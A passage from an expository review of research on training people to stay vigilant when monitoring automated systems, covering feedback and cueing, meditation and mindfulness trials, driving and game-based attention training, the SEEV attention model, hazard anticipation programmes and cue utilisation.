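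A second paper from the same group had a less favourable result. Szalma, Hancock, Warm and colleagues (2006), in *Training for Vigilance: Using Predictive Power to Evaluate Feedback Effectiveness*, compared continuous feedback, feedback given only part of the time, and no feedback. Both kinds of feedback made observers more cautious without making them more sensitive. Feedback also raised the share of "signal" reports that were correct (positive predictive power) but lowered the share of "no signal" judgements that were correct (negative predictive power).

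Extra caution can produce this pattern on its own. The observer in the earlier worked example starts with 16 hits from 20 signals and 20 false alarms from 400 other events, so 44% of the reports are right (16 of 36), as are 99.0% of the "no signal" judgements (380 of 384). If the observer becomes more cautious and scores 13 hits and 8 false alarms, 62% of the reports are right (13 of 21), but only 98.2% of the "no signal" judgements are (392 of 399). Sensitivity has hardly changed. The observer raises fewer false alarms but now misses seven signals instead of four, which is a worse result for someone who supervises an automated system because its rare failures are dangerous.

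In their systematic review, *Knowledge of Results (KR) and Vigilance*, Diaz and Hancock (2025) report that feedback on accuracy tended to make people more accurate but slower, while feedback on response time made them faster but less accurate. A trainer therefore has to decide whether a late detection or a wrong one would do more harm.

### Does feedback teach or motivate?

Feedback can improve performance even when it is false. Jane Mackworth gave observers feedback at random, regardless of what they had done, and they still improved. According to See, people who judge their own performance do as well as people who receive accurate feedback from the experimenter, although their own judgements tend to be wrong. Goals and payment also improve performance. None of these methods teaches people what a signal looks like, which suggests that feedback works by making them try harder.

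When feedback stops, the performance of people who had it continuously declines more steeply than that of people who had it only part of the time. This is further evidence that feedback works by motivating people, because those who have come to expect a reward every time also slacken most when it ends. See concludes that feedback during a watch motivates people rather than instructing them. If so, trainers should withhold some of the feedback towards the end of a course, because most monitoring jobs provide none.

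The case for learning depends on what happens when the task changes. In a simultaneous task, the observer can see everything to be compared at once, such as two bars of which one may be taller. In a successive task, the observer compares what is visible with a remembered standard. For example, both bars might grow together, so that only someone who remembers their usual height can tell. Lanzetta and colleagues gave people both versions in 1987 and found that people detected more signals in the simultaneous task. Detections in that task held steady until the bars appeared 48 times a minute, but in the successive task they had already dropped at 24.

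Monitoring automation involves both kinds of comparison. A pilot makes a simultaneous comparison when checking one altimeter against the other, but has to remember what is normal when judging whether the thrust is too low for that stage of the approach.

If feedback only made people try harder, the extra effort should help with both simultaneous and successive tasks. Szalma (1997) designed an experiment to test this for his master's thesis. An earlier experiment had changed both the display and the kind of comparison, so nobody could tell which change had limited the transfer. Szalma's final test was a simultaneous task in which people judged whether lines were aligned. One group trained on that task, a second on a simultaneous task with a different display, in which they judged distances, and a third on a successive task that also involved distances. If the second group did better on the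 test than the third, the difference would be due to the kind of comparison.

*Moving Vigilance Out of the Laboratory* (Daly, Murphy and colleagues, 2017) summarises research on feedback training, some of it by Szalma, a co-author of the paper. Training on a simultaneous task helped with other simultaneous tasks, and training on a successive task helped with other successive tasks, but neither helped with the other kind. Effort alone does not easily explain this. Extra effort might achieve less in the harder successive task, but that would not explain why training on the successive task failed to help with the simultaneous one.

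Diaz and Hancock tried to separate the effects of information and motivation in feedback. Their participants watched two-digit numbers for half an hour and pressed a key when the two digits were equal or differed by one. An "informational" group saw a word naming each outcome and their response time in milliseconds. A "motivational" group saw a smiling face after a hit and an angry one after an error. Of the other three groups, one saw the word "Saved" after each response, one saw a neutral face, and one saw nothing. Among the 119 people in the analysis, the informational group responded faster than the group that saw nothing. Diaz and Hancock found no other differences in speed, and none in hits, false alarms or sensitivity. They conclude that feedback works through information.

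The experiment is weaker evidence for this than it first appears. The faces did not make people more motivated, as measured by a questionnaire afterwards, so the experiment did not test the effect of motivation. The faces also gave people information, because they showed whether each response was right. The informational group saw its response times as well, and it improved only in speed. It was not reliably faster than the group that saw "Saved", the comparison meant to rule out an effect of merely seeing a word. Diaz and Hancock suggest that people used their response times to set themselves goals, which is a form of motivation.

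The two explanations are compatible, since feedback could make people try harder and also teach them what to look for. The evidence for each comes largely from different measurements. The effects of false feedback and payment show that people monitor better when they have a reason to care, while selective transfer shows that they retain something specific from training. This learning is more valuable to a trainer than the added effort, because an employer can supply incentives without a course. But because the learning is specific, practice at spotting a mismatch between two displays may not help someone notice that a single reading is wrong.

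A third effect of feedback may be that people who repeatedly hear "false alarm" adjust sooner to the rarity of signals. Craig described this adjustment, and Szalma and colleagues think it made their students more cautious as the watch went on. It would change the response criterion without increasing effort or skill, and could explain the experiment in which feedback only made people more cautious.

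### Searching for bombs in a simulator

Most of this research used simple figures on an otherwise empty screen. Szalma's group, funded by the US Army Research Institute, moved the method into VBS2, a military training simulator built on video-game technology. As Daly and colleagues describe it, trainees went on a foot patrol to clear a route of improvised bombs. The program moved them along at a steady pace while they looked for suspicious objects such as fuel cans, command wires and pressure plates, and it gave the feedback "Correct", "Miss" or "False Alarm". They then went on a similar patrol without feedback.

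*The Effect Of Knowledge Of Results For Training Vigilance* (Teo, Schmidt and colleagues, 2012) reports that trainees who received feedback found more targets and responded faster than those who did not, both in training and in the later test without feedback. Researchers have since found the same benefit with soldiers as well as students, in a series of four experiments. This is the best evidence that feedback training can work with moving, cluttered scenes. It does not show that training prevents the vigilance decrement, because the trainees' performance did not decline in either patrol.

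The trainees became less engaged and more distressed during training, and they increasingly coped by mentally avoiding the task. Feedback was probably not the cause. In *The Effects Of Feedback In Vigilance Training* (2013), Teo, Schmidt and colleagues found that feedback made no substantial difference to workload or stress, although the improvement in detection again outlasted the training. Trainees can therefore get better at keeping watch and still find it just as unpleasant, which matters if the skill needs regular practice.

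The group also tested whether the training suits some people better than others. In *The Effects Of Individual Differences On Vigilance Training And Performance*, Teo, Schmidt and colleagues (2014) measured traits including proneness to boredom, control of attention and conscientiousness. These traits generally affected neither performance nor the benefit of training, so an employer would have little reason to select trainees by them. However, in *The Effect Of Video Game Play On Performance In A Vigilance Task*, Schmidt, Teo and colleagues (2012) found that video game players did better than non-players whether or not they had the feedback training. An experiment in a game-like simulator therefore needs similar numbers of players in each group.

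The simulator test closely resembled the training, and the trainees were looking for kinds of object they already knew. The results therefore don't show whether they would notice a new kind of bomb, or would still do better some months later. Daly and colleagues call sustained attention "a perishable skill" and say that trainees must keep practising to maintain their gains.

### SkySpotter

Daly and colleagues planned to encourage that practice with SkySpotter, a web-based training game for drone operators. The US Navy's training systems division supported the project. Drone missions can last 12 hours or more, and the designers wanted operators to be able to train whenever they needed to.

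The player looks straight down as a rural landscape passes below, and has to spot targets among buildings, vehicles, people and animals. Training scenarios give feedback on hits, misses and false alarms, but test scenarios do not. Before playing, the player answers questions on topics such as sleep, caffeine and experience with games. The program uses these answers and past scores to recommend a difficulty level, and tracks progress in a personal profile. The story, characters and levels are meant to encourage people to return to the game.

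The designers planned first to measure how visible each target was. They would show people two short clips of the same scene and ask which one contained a target. Because one clip always contains a target, a person's general readiness to report targets has little effect on the answer. They would use the same procedure to measure how altitude, speed and distracting objects affect detection. Next they would build a watch of 15 to 30 minutes and check that detection declined and stress rose, as they do in the laboratory. Finally, they would test the game elements and compare training with and without feedback by measuring performance on a later watch that gave no feedback.

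That last comparison is the one that could show whether SkySpotter works. The 2017 chapter presents it only as a plan, and no evaluation of the finished game appears to have been published since. Even a successful trial might not show whether adapting the difficulty to each trainee helps. Daly and colleagues note that this is unclear for similar programs, probably because building a second, non-adaptive version for comparison costs too much. They also face a design conflict, because the game must be monotonous enough to exercise vigilance but interesting enough to play again.

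### Cues in advance

A trainer can also announce each signal before it appears, a method called cueing. The trainee then sees every signal while paying attention to it, including faint ones that would otherwise go unnoticed. Feedback on a miss, by contrast, usually comes after the signal has gone.

In an early comparison of five ways to train people for a simple listening task, cueing gave the best results and knowledge of results was less effective. The methods differed most in how many false alarms the trainees raised. The researchers tentatively concluded that trainees need more information about the signal and less about their own responses. A more recent experiment on change deafness, the failure to notice a change in surrounding sounds, fits this conclusion. Simple feedback on performance helped people notice more changes but also led them to raise more false alarms. Feedback made Szalma's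 observers more cautious, so it can evidently move the response criterion in either direction.

Attwood and Wiener let trainees choose between the two methods, and the trainees spent more time on feedback than on cueing. That doesn't show which taught them more, as people may prefer finding out how they did to being told what is coming. The weakness of cueing is that trainees never have to decide for themselves whether a signal is present, which operators must do at work. Cues can show trainees what signals look like early on, and feedback can correct their decisions later. Wiener and Attwood had already tested such a combination in 1968.

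### Known targets and known answers

Both methods require signals to learn from. If a real signal comes once an hour, a trainee gets feedback on at most eight signals in an eight-hour shift. Trainers therefore make signals much more frequent than they are at work, which leads trainees to expect them too often. Gawron (2019), in *The Watching*, reports that performance declines more during a watch for newly trained operators than for experienced ones, and that the decline was smaller when signals had been rare in training. One theory is that frequent signals teach trainees to respond only to strong ones, although Baddeley and Colquhoun's observers reported signals more readily when they were common. Some long watches with signals at a realistic rate would correct trainees' expectations, but they offer little feedback.

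The trainer must also know the right answer when the trainee responds. This is easy in a simulator, because the program places the targets, such as a fuel can beside the road. It is often impossible at work, where nobody can tell an operator about a missed sensor failure if nobody else noticed it. Gawron lists feedback among the remedies that are difficult to apply at work. Employers can plant artificial targets or have observers assess their own performance, as See suggests for sentries. Self-assessment may keep people trying, but it can't correct a mistaken idea of what a signal looks like.

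Above all, training with feedback requires someone to decide in advance what counts as a signal. A sentence or a few pictures can define a needle that swings too far or a list of objects that bomb-makers use. A trainer could have scored whether the pilots of flight 1951 called out the low airspeed. But the trainer could have used feedback to teach them that a failed left altimeter might close the throttles only if the trainer already knew this could happen.

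## Meditation, attention exercises and games as general training

Training attention itself is more ambitious than teaching people to detect particular signals, because it aims to help them notice more in any monitoring job, including failures nobody foresaw. Researchers have tried this with meditation, computer exercises and video games. People usually get better at whatever they practise, so the main question is how far the improvement carries over to other tasks. Psychologists call improvement on similar tasks near transfer and improvement on quite different tasks far transfer. Breath meditation would have to produce far transfer to help a control-room operator notice a drifting gauge.

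### Three months on retreat

MacLean, Ferrer and colleagues (2010), in *Intensive meditation training improves perceptual discrimination and sustained attention*, tested an unusually large amount of meditation, about five hours a day for three months, or roughly 450 hours in all. Trainees mainly practised keeping their attention on the sensation of breathing. Sixty experienced meditators, aged 22 to 69, took part. Half went on a retreat in Colorado, while the other half, matched for age, sex and experience, joined a waiting list. The waiting group travelled to the retreat centre for the same tests and had its own three-month retreat later.

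In the test, a vertical line flashed on a screen about every two seconds for 32 minutes. Nine lines in ten were long, and participants had to respond to the short ones. Beforehand, a program adjusted the length of the short line until each person could tell it from the long one with a set accuracy, usually 75%. A person with finer perception could reach that accuracy with lines closer in length.

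During the first retreat, the meditators, unlike the waiting group, learned to distinguish lines that were closer in length. But their detection still declined during the test as steeply as before. The researchers had readjusted the short line before each test, which made the task harder for anyone whose perception had improved. For the second retreat, they kept each person's short line at its starting length. Sensitivity then rose, and detection declined less steeply during the test.

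The difference between the two retreats suggests that the meditators gained finer perception more than stamina. An unchanged task became easier once they could see the difference between the lines more clearly, and detection tends to decline less in easier tasks. That would be useful at work, because signals there do not get fainter as the operator improves. The evidence from the second retreat is weaker because the researchers had no untrained group left to test at the same time and had to compare the meditators with their own earlier results from when they were on the waiting list.

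Zanesco, King and colleagues found similar gains after a one-month retreat (*Executive control and felt concentrative engagement following intensive meditation training*, 2013). Clifford Saron, one of the researchers, acknowledged in a UC Davis announcement about the three-month study that nobody knows how little training would be enough.

The participants in the three-month retreats took a related test again about six months, 18 months and seven years later. In this version, they responded to the long lines and held back for the short ones. Their average accuracy did not clearly fall over the seven years, but it is statistically clear only that they kept at least half their gain for about four years after the first retreat and two after the second. Their response times had become steadier during the retreats, but most of that benefit disappeared within a year.

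These results provide little evidence about people who stop practising, because everyone who reported their practice had continued to meditate, for a median of about 1,900 hours over the seven years. The group as a whole did not improve further with this practice. Among participants from the second retreat, older people who meditated more kept more of their accuracy, but they may also have differed in health or habits.

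### Eight weeks against a comparable course

A waiting list is a weak comparison because people who have just spent three months training their attention may expect to do better on an attention test, and so try harder, than people still waiting. In the retreat study, participants knew which group they were in before their first test. Expectations could matter a great deal, since observers in feedback experiments improved even when the feedback was random.

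MacCoon, MacLean and colleagues (2014) dealt with this problem in *No Sustained Attention Differences in a Longitudinal Randomized Trial* by giving the comparison group its own course. They randomly assigned 63 people with no meditation experience to one of two eight-week programmes. One was mindfulness-based stress reduction, a widely used secular course that includes meditation and yoga. The other covered nutrition, exercise, posture and relaxing to music. Both had weekly classes, one full-day session and 45 minutes of homework six days a week, and participants in each averaged about 30 hours of homework. Participants took their first test before learning which course they would attend.

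The test was a 24-minute version of the line task. On a scale where 1 is perfect, average sensitivity was between 0.90 and 0.91 in both groups before the course, after it and four months later. These flat scores are weaker evidence against meditation than they seem, because the program readjusted the short line before every test, as it had during the first retreat, and this cancelled out much of any improvement in perception.

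The adjusted line length is more informative, because it was free to change. Both groups came to distinguish lines that were more alike. Right after the courses, the mindfulness group had gained more, though the difference was not statistically reliable in the simpler analysis. A more complex analysis favoured mindfulness at both later tests, but in the raw averages the comparison group had gained slightly more after four months.

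The mindfulness group's performance also seemed to decline less during the test after the course. MacCoon and colleagues did not count this as an improvement, because the group had started the test worse than the comparison group and so had less room to decline.

Eight weeks may be too short, but the retreat differed from the course in other ways. Its participants were already committed meditators, lived together away from their usual work, and followed a traditional Buddhist method. An employer therefore cannot assume that adding hours to an ordinary course would reproduce the retreat's results.

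### Soldiers preparing to deploy

Armed forces are interested in much shorter programmes. *Minds "At Attention"* (Jha, Morrison and colleagues, 2015) compared two eight-hour courses for American soldiers due to go to Afghanistan. One course devoted half of its class time to mindfulness exercises and discussion of them. The other devoted an eighth to them and the rest to lectures and discussion about stress and resilience. The comparison groups, civilians and Marine reservists preparing for Iraq, took no course.

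Everyone took a version of the test that Robertson's group designed to encourage thoughtless responding. Digits appeared one after another, and participants pressed a key for every digit except 3, which came up 5% of the time. They took the test before and after an eight-week period that was demanding for the military groups.

| Group | Wrong presses for the digit 3 after eight weeks, adjusted for first score | Change in sensitivity over the eight weeks |
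|---|---|---|
| Civilians, no course | 53% | No reliable change |
| Soldiers, practice-based course | 56% | No reliable change |
| Soldiers, lecture-based course | 64% | Fell |
| Marines, no course | 71% | Fell |

The practice-based course appears to have protected attention during a hard period without raising it above its starting level. The analysis did not examine whether the course also slowed the decline in attention within a single watch.

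The groups were not equivalent, though. The researchers assigned whole units to the courses, so one course had infantry and the other artillery, and they recruited the Marines separately because the Marines were available. The lecture group also began with higher sensitivity than the practice group, so part of its decline may have been a return to its usual level. That cannot explain why the Marines' sensitivity, which started low, fell further, but the Marines belonged to another service and were preparing for another mission.

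The researchers assigned the soldiers 30 minutes of homework a day, or 28 hours over the eight weeks, but the practice group reported an average of only about three hours in total and the lecture group about 80 minutes. If the practice-based course did work, either very little practice was enough or something in the classes besides the exercises was responsible.

*Mindfulness Training in Military Settings* (Jha, Izaguirre and Adler, 2025) describes a later trial with a better comparison. Researchers assigned groups of active-duty personnel to mindfulness or "positivity training", with the same hours and equally expert trainers. Accuracy on the digit test fell in both groups, but by about 80% less in the mindfulness group. This makes it harder to attribute the whole benefit to an enthusiastic instructor's attention. However, a study that offered 5 to 10 minutes of mindfulness a day for ten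 days found no change in measured cognitive performance.

The same review cites a meta-analysis of 111 studies, mostly of civilians, which found small to moderate benefits on laboratory tests of attention and memory. It also cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged the overall effects of mindfulness to be small and the evidence on attention, from 23 studies, to be of moderate strength. The review argues that a small effect can be worthwhile if a whole force receives the training, and that people who practise more tend to benefit more. However, that link may not be causal, because participants choose how much to practise, and conscientious soldiers may both practise more and try harder on the tests.

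There is less evidence from real work. One military study found better marksmanship after mindfulness training, but a shooter concentrates briefly on a known target, whereas a monitor may wait hours for an unknown one. *Mindfulness-Based Attention Training in the Navy* (Roemer, Sutton and colleagues, 2023) reports a study of 17 junior officers in New Zealand, enough to test whether a course is practical but too few to estimate its effect precisely. None of these trials measured how well people supervise an automated system.

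### Alertness exercises and driving on real roads

Computer exercises are easier to standardise than meditation, and a program can make them harder as the trainee improves. In *The drive-wise project*, Casutt, Theill and colleagues (2014) compared such exercises with practice in a driving simulator. They randomly assigned 91 drivers aged 62 to 87 to attention exercises, simulator training or no training. Each kind of training took ten 40-minute sessions over five weeks, and 77 people completed the study.

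Trainees spent half of each attention session on alertness exercises, in which they watched the road from a motorcycle that steered itself and pressed a button when something blocked the way. They spent the other half on a vigilance exercise that closely resembled monitoring a self-driving car. They sat in a virtual car that drove straight ahead at a constant speed. Occasionally another car overtook, and they had to press a button when its brake lights came on. As trainees improved, other cars overtook less often and the scenery became emptier.

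The simulator group drove actively through towns, countryside and motorways. Traffic grew heavier from session to session, and more of the other drivers broke the rules. Sometimes a child ran into the road. Trainees received feedback on their errors and reaction times afterwards.

Before and after training, everyone drove their own car on a 25 km route in and around Zurich. A driving instructor who did not know their group rated skills such as observing traffic, using mirrors and choosing the right speed. The results differed by type of test:

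- **The practised exercises:** The attention group reached steadily higher levels. The simulator group made fewer errors on test drives that had not been part of its training.
- **Computer tests of attention, reaction and reasoning:** The two trained groups together improved more than the untrained group, with no reliable difference between them.
- **Real roads:** The simulator group improved more than the attention group, by about half a standard deviation.

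The road result is less secure than it sounds because Casutt and colleagues used a one-sided test, which looks for a difference only in the predicted direction, and the result just passed. The usual two-sided test would have given a probability of about 0.095, above the conventional limit of 0.05. The two trained groups together did not improve reliably more than the untrained group, and the researchers did not compare the simulator group alone with the untrained one. The trial therefore gives some evidence that simulator practice improves driving on the road more than attention exercises do, but it does not establish that either is better than no training.

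Simulator sickness also forced seven of the 39 people assigned to the simulator to quit, which may have left a hardier group. The volunteers drove about three times as far each year as the Swiss average for their age, so they may have had less to gain than other older drivers.

The trial's attention group practised something close to supervising an automated car, but the road test measured active driving. Nobody tested whether these trainees would have noticed more hazards after half an hour in a car that drove itself.

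Speed-of-processing training has better evidence of improving driving. People practise identifying objects at the centre and edge of a screen from ever shorter glimpses. Among the studies that Casutt and colleagues review, one found safer driving 18 months after this training, and another found fewer crashes over five years. Such evidence of a benefit in everyday life is rare. But these results come from older drivers, some of them at high risk, whose perception may have slowed, and they may not apply to a healthy 40-year-old pilot.

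### Action games and shifting priorities

Action video games make players watch the edges of the screen and track several fast-moving targets, so they might train some of the skills needed to monitor automation. *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques* (Al-Shargie, Tariq and colleagues, 2019) reports that players detect more signals than non-players in vigilance tasks, respond faster and find the work less demanding. Most of this evidence compares people who already play with people who don't, and people with good attention may be more drawn to such games.

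Experiments that assign people to play avoid this problem. Al-Shargie and colleagues cite one with 179 people in which computer-game training improved sustained attention and multitasking. Two 2018 meta-analyses of such experiments disagreed. Bediou and colleagues found a modest benefit from action games, while Sala and colleagues found little or no benefit from video games of any kind. The effect of expectations is hard to rule out here too, because players know which game they played and may guess what it should improve.

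The psychologist Daniel Gopher used a game more deliberately, choosing *Space Fortress*, which researchers built to study learning. The player steers a ship, attacks a fortress and deals with mines at the same time. Gopher asked trainees to prioritize one part of the game for a while, then another, without abandoning the rest. He wanted to teach them how much attention each part needs and how much their performance suffers when they neglect the others.

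In 1994 Gopher and colleagues reported a test at the Israeli Air Force's flight school. Cadets who had spent ten hours on the game later flew better than matched cadets who had not played it, and the air force added the game to its regular training. This is far transfer from a screen game to flying an aircraft. It is also relevant to monitoring, because interruptions by other tasks cause many of pilots' misses. But the comparison group played no other game, so extra practice under pressure or greater motivation may explain some of the benefit. The cadets were also flying the aircraft themselves, not supervising an autopilot.

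### Why far transfer is in dispute

The general record of attention and memory exercises supports the sceptics. Casutt and colleagues note that most such training of older adults has improved performance only on tasks very similar to those practised. Jha and colleagues agree that the benefits of computer exercises for military personnel have mostly not carried over beyond the training context. They argue that mindfulness is different because distractions keep changing and trainees must notice for themselves that their attention has wandered, whereas a computer exercise supplies the prompts.

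This argument is plausible for a pilot whose mind wanders while nothing is happening. It also fits the finding that simulator practice and Gopher's game worked better than narrower exercises, since both make people manage changing demands. But complex training could also help simply because it shares more with the job, as a driving simulator includes much of what a driver does on the road. To separate the two explanations, a trial would have to compare general training with equally demanding practice at the job itself, then test both groups on a new kind of failure.

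## Learning which inconspicuous cues to look for

A trainer can also teach people where and when to look, rather than trying to improve their general attention. This training is close to the job, so it depends less on far transfer than meditation or games do. It has to change what people notice when no bright or loud signal draws their attention. A model from aviation research describes what a trainer can change.

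### Why people notice a faint cue

The psychologist Christopher Wickens and his colleagues built the SEEV model to predict where people look when several displays compete for their attention. The letters stand for four influences:

- Salience is how strongly a place draws the eye through brightness, contrast or movement.
- Effort is the cost of looking there, such as having to turn away from the main display.
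- Expectancy is how likely the person thinks it is that the place will show something new.
- Value is how much that information matters to the person's task.

A place attracts more looks as its salience, expectancy and value rise, and fewer as the effort rises. In a simple version, people divide their attention in proportion to each place's score:

score = salience − effort + expectancy + value

Researchers can give the four terms different weights, but equal weights are enough for this example, which uses invented numbers. A pilot has only two places to look, a flashing panel and a small label that names the autopilot's current mode.

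| Place | Salience | Effort | Expectancy | Value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flashing panel | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Mode label, before training | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Mode label, after training | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 |

Before training, the label has 3 of the 8 points and gets 37.5% of the pilot's attention. If an instructor teaches the pilot to expect changes there, expectancy rises from 1 to 3, and the label then has 5 of 10 points and gets 50%. The panel has not changed, but its share falls from 62.5% to 50% because the extra attention to a newly taught cue must be taken from something else.

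Making the label brighter or moving it closer is the designer's job, so training has to work on expectancy and value. Training often can't raise value much, since any pilot already knows that airspeed matters. Expectancy is more promising, but people who watch a reliable system learn, correctly, that most of its indications rarely show anything new. That daily experience works against a general instruction to look more often.

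It may be better to tie the expectation to a moment, such as full flap extension, when the pilot needs to watch the thrust levers for only a few seconds. Mumaw and colleagues describe a situation model that supplies such expectations.

The model predicts people's eye movements fairly well. Wickens and Sebok tested it against records of where pilots looked in a realistic, automated Boeing 747 cockpit, and the predicted and actual distributions of attention correlated at 0.85. An extended version called N-SEEV predicts whether and how fast people notice a change. In a simpler simulation, its predictions of how pilots noticed new mode labels had a correlation above 0.95 with the results. This correlation compares average results across conditions, so it doesn't show that the model can predict which pilot will miss which label.

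Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009) applied N-SEEV to a problem closer to that of flight 1951. They gathered 25 studies that had measured how often pilots missed unexpected events, and used the results to test the model's account of why pilots overlook faint changes away from the centre of their gaze. People can miss bright alerts too. Steelman, McCarley and Wickens point out in *Modeling the control of attention in visual workspaces* that the current task and the surrounding display also affect whether anyone notices an alert. On flight 1951, a flashing amber box failed to attract the attention of three pilots. These studies tested predictions rather than training courses, however, and the best evidence on whether training can change where people look comes from driving.

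### Teaching new drivers to expect what they cannot see

Many dangers on the road start as latent hazards. *A Simulator-Based Evaluation of Two Hazard Anticipation Training Programs for Novice Drivers* (AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, 2020) defines these as situations with no visible threat yet, but from which one could emerge. A parked lorry beside a pedestrian crossing is an example. Inexperienced drivers are less likely to notice such places. Hazard anticipation is the skill of using indirect signs to recognise where a danger may appear, before it is visible. Latent hazards are a hard case for the SEEV model because the driver has to look where there is nothing to see, and only expectancy and value can prompt the driver to look there.

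Researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst developed a computer program, Risk Awareness and Perception Training (RAPT), to teach this skill. In the first version, trainees saw a road from above and dragged yellow ovals onto places that could hide a threat and red circles onto the spots where it would emerge. Later versions used photographs taken from the driver's seat every few seconds. Thomas, Rilea and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of the Safety Benefits of the Risk Awareness and Perception Training*, describe the version that they tested in California:

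1. The trainee goes through nine sequences of photographs, clicking wherever he or she would look while driving. The program gives no feedback.
2. For each of the nine situations, the program then shows a diagram and explains the danger.
3. The trainee goes through the photographs of that situation again. After a click on the right area, the program congratulates the trainee and circles the hazard in red.
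4. If the trainee misses it, the program repeats the explanation and the photographs once. After a second miss, it circles the hazard and explains why the situation is dangerous.
5. The trainee repeats the original test, again without feedback.

In one sequence, cars in the left lane of a four-lane road hide part of a pedestrian crossing, and the right place to click is just in front of the leading car. In another, an oncoming car waiting to turn left hides whatever is behind it, and the share of trainees who clicked there rose from 6% before the training to 82% afterwards. The average number of hazards identified across all nine situations rose from 2.0 to 6.8. But the test reused the photographs from the training, and the comparison group did not take it twice, so these gains provide little evidence about driving.

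Earlier experiments are more convincing on that point because they tracked drivers' eyes. In a simulator, trained novices looked at the critical area 77% of the time and untrained novices 40%. On real roads, the figures were 64% and 37%. The benefit was still present a week later and extended to situations unlike those in the training. This is the harder kind of transfer, to a changed task. Trainees had apparently learned general principles, such as that a large vehicle can hide a person, and could apply them on unfamiliar streets.

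### Fewer crashes, perhaps

Drivers can crash even when they look in the right place. NHTSA, the American road safety agency, summarises a review in which every study found better hazard perception after training, but none counted crashes. The agency therefore funded the California trial.

Thomas and colleagues recruited 5,251 people aged 16 to 18 at six licensing offices, just after they had passed their driving test. Each office gave everyone the full program one week and only the initial test the next. The full program took 17.5 minutes on average, including about eight minutes of training. The researchers then obtained a year of crash records from the state.

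Overall, the trained group had 8.2 crashes per 100 drivers and the comparison group 8.9, a difference that could easily be chance. Trained men had 23.7% fewer crashes than untrained men, or roughly 8 per 100 drivers instead of 11. Trained women had an estimated 10.7% more crashes than untrained women, which was not statistically significant. Both estimates are very uncertain, with 95% confidence intervals from about 5% to 42% fewer crashes for men, and from 16% fewer to 46% more for women.

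There are several reasons to doubt that just eight minutes of training lowered crash rates by nearly a quarter. The difference between the sexes only just reached significance (p = 0.047). Training had no detectable effect on how soon drivers first crashed or on their traffic violations. Among the men, the lower rates were confined to 17- and 18-year-olds, while trained 16-year-olds had slightly more crashes than untrained ones.

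The test scores also count against the idea that men crashed less because they had learned to anticipate hazards. Men and women improved by the same amount, 4.8 hazards out of nine, so a difference in learning does not explain the difference in crashes. Drivers who scored higher or improved more did not have fewer crashes either. These results are not conclusive, because nine photographs are a coarse measure of skill and crashes are rare. Still, the evidence that RAPT changes where new drivers look is much stronger than the evidence that it prevents crashes.

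A British trial was less encouraging. Helman and Weekley's *Driver2020* (2024) reports that learners randomly offered three online modules of hazard perception training had about as many collisions in their first year as learners offered nothing. However, take-up of the five programmes in the trial ranged from only 3% to 16%. Even if the training prevented a quarter of its users' collisions, 16% take-up would reduce collisions in the whole group by only 4%. With about 800 learners in the training group and 950 in the comparison group, the trial was too small to detect that reduction.

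The learners who did use the modules reported needing fewer attempts to pass the theory test and speeding less in their first three months than matched learners in the comparison group. But people who complete optional safety training may be more careful to begin with. The trial's main lesson for employers is about attendance, which they can require. Helman and Weekley note that adding a hazard perception test to driver licensing, which requires everyone to reach a minimum standard, has been beneficial.

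### Telling, showing and practising

The same British trial offered other learners a classroom course, which moved online during the pandemic. It covered knowledge, skills and attitudes, and it did not reduce collisions either. Helman and Weekley observe that education and training have generally done less for new drivers' safety than changes to the licensing system, such as limits on driving at night.

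A small Israeli experiment suggests that explanation alone may not be enough. In 2014 Meir, Borowsky and Oron-Gilad divided 40 young novice drivers into four groups. The first watched films of traffic and pressed a button whenever they detected a hazard. The second received a tutorial with written material and filmed examples but did not have to respond. The third had a short version of both, and the fourth, the comparison group, had a general road safety tutorial. About a week later, everyone looked for hazards in new films. The two groups that had practised responding were more aware of potential hazards than the comparison group, while the group that had only read and watched showed no clear advantage.

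The experiment had about ten people in each group, so it could have missed a modest benefit from the tutorial. Still, its result fits the design of RAPT, which requires trainees to choose a location before they see the answer. Someone who watches an instructor circle a hazard may find it obvious and never discover that they would have looked elsewhere.

How long the learning lasts is less certain. Thomas and colleagues cite one study of a different program in which drivers' improved scanning faded with time. A larger trial, which began in July 2024 and aims to enrol 8,000 people, may help answer the question. It compares the driving and crash rates of people trained in hazard perception or in maintaining attention with those of people who receive neither kind of training.

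### Measuring how people use cues

An instructor can list the places where a pedestrian might step out. In many control rooms the useful cues are harder to list, partly because experienced operators can't always say what they respond to. Mark Wiggins, a psychologist at Macquarie University, studies this problem as cue utilisation, which is how readily a person draws on remembered links between a feature and what it usually means. For example, a small dip in voltage on one line might suggest a particular fault to a power network operator before any alarm sounds.

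Wiggins and his colleagues measure the ability with a set of computer tasks called EXPERTise, which they adapt to each occupation. The version for power operators has five:

| Task | What the person does | What suggests high cue utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Finds the important feature in a display | A fast response |
| Recognition | Classifies a display after a brief look | Accuracy |
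| Association | Rates how closely pairs of terms are related | Ratings that differ widely between pairs |
| Discrimination | Rates how much each item of information matters to a decision | Ratings that differ widely between items |
| Prioritisation | Looks up information about a problem | Choosing items by relevance, not in the order listed |

Novices tend to rate every item as fairly relevant, while experts rate a few as decisive and dismiss the rest, a difference that a written exam would miss. The researchers use the combined results to sort people into groups with higher and lower cue utilisation.

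Wiggins reports that the method has consistently distinguished better from weaker performers in power transmission control, paediatric intensive care, audiology and aviation. In theory, someone who recognises cues easily should need less effort to monitor. In *Cue-based processing capacity, cognitive load and the completion of simulated short-duration vigilance tasks*, Small, Wiggins and Loveday start from the idea that attention is limited and ask whether cue utilisation is related to how well people sustain it.

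Tests on working operators give this theory some support. In *Control Room Operators' Cue Utilization Predicts Cognitive Resource Consumption During Regular Operational Tasks*, Sturman, Wiggins and colleagues (2019) found that during ordinary work, qualified operators with higher cue utilisation showed smaller changes in blood oxygen at the front of the brain, which suggests a lower mental load. In a separate test, Sturman and colleagues gave power distribution operators a long visual search task based on their work. Those with higher cue utilisation responded faster but were no more accurate. Speed is useful when an aircraft is about to stall, but the result doesn't suggest that these operators would miss fewer faults.

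*Cue utilization differentiates resource allocation during sustained attention simulated rail control tasks*, by Sturman, Wiggins and colleagues, describes another experiment, in which people ran a simulated railway for 30 minutes. The cues lay in the patterns the trains followed, which participants had to discover for themselves. Some participants rerouted trains only infrequently, while others did so periodically. Someone who discovers such a pattern knows which train to expect next and can save effort for the exceptions. As the title indicates, cue utilisation was related to how people distributed their mental resources.

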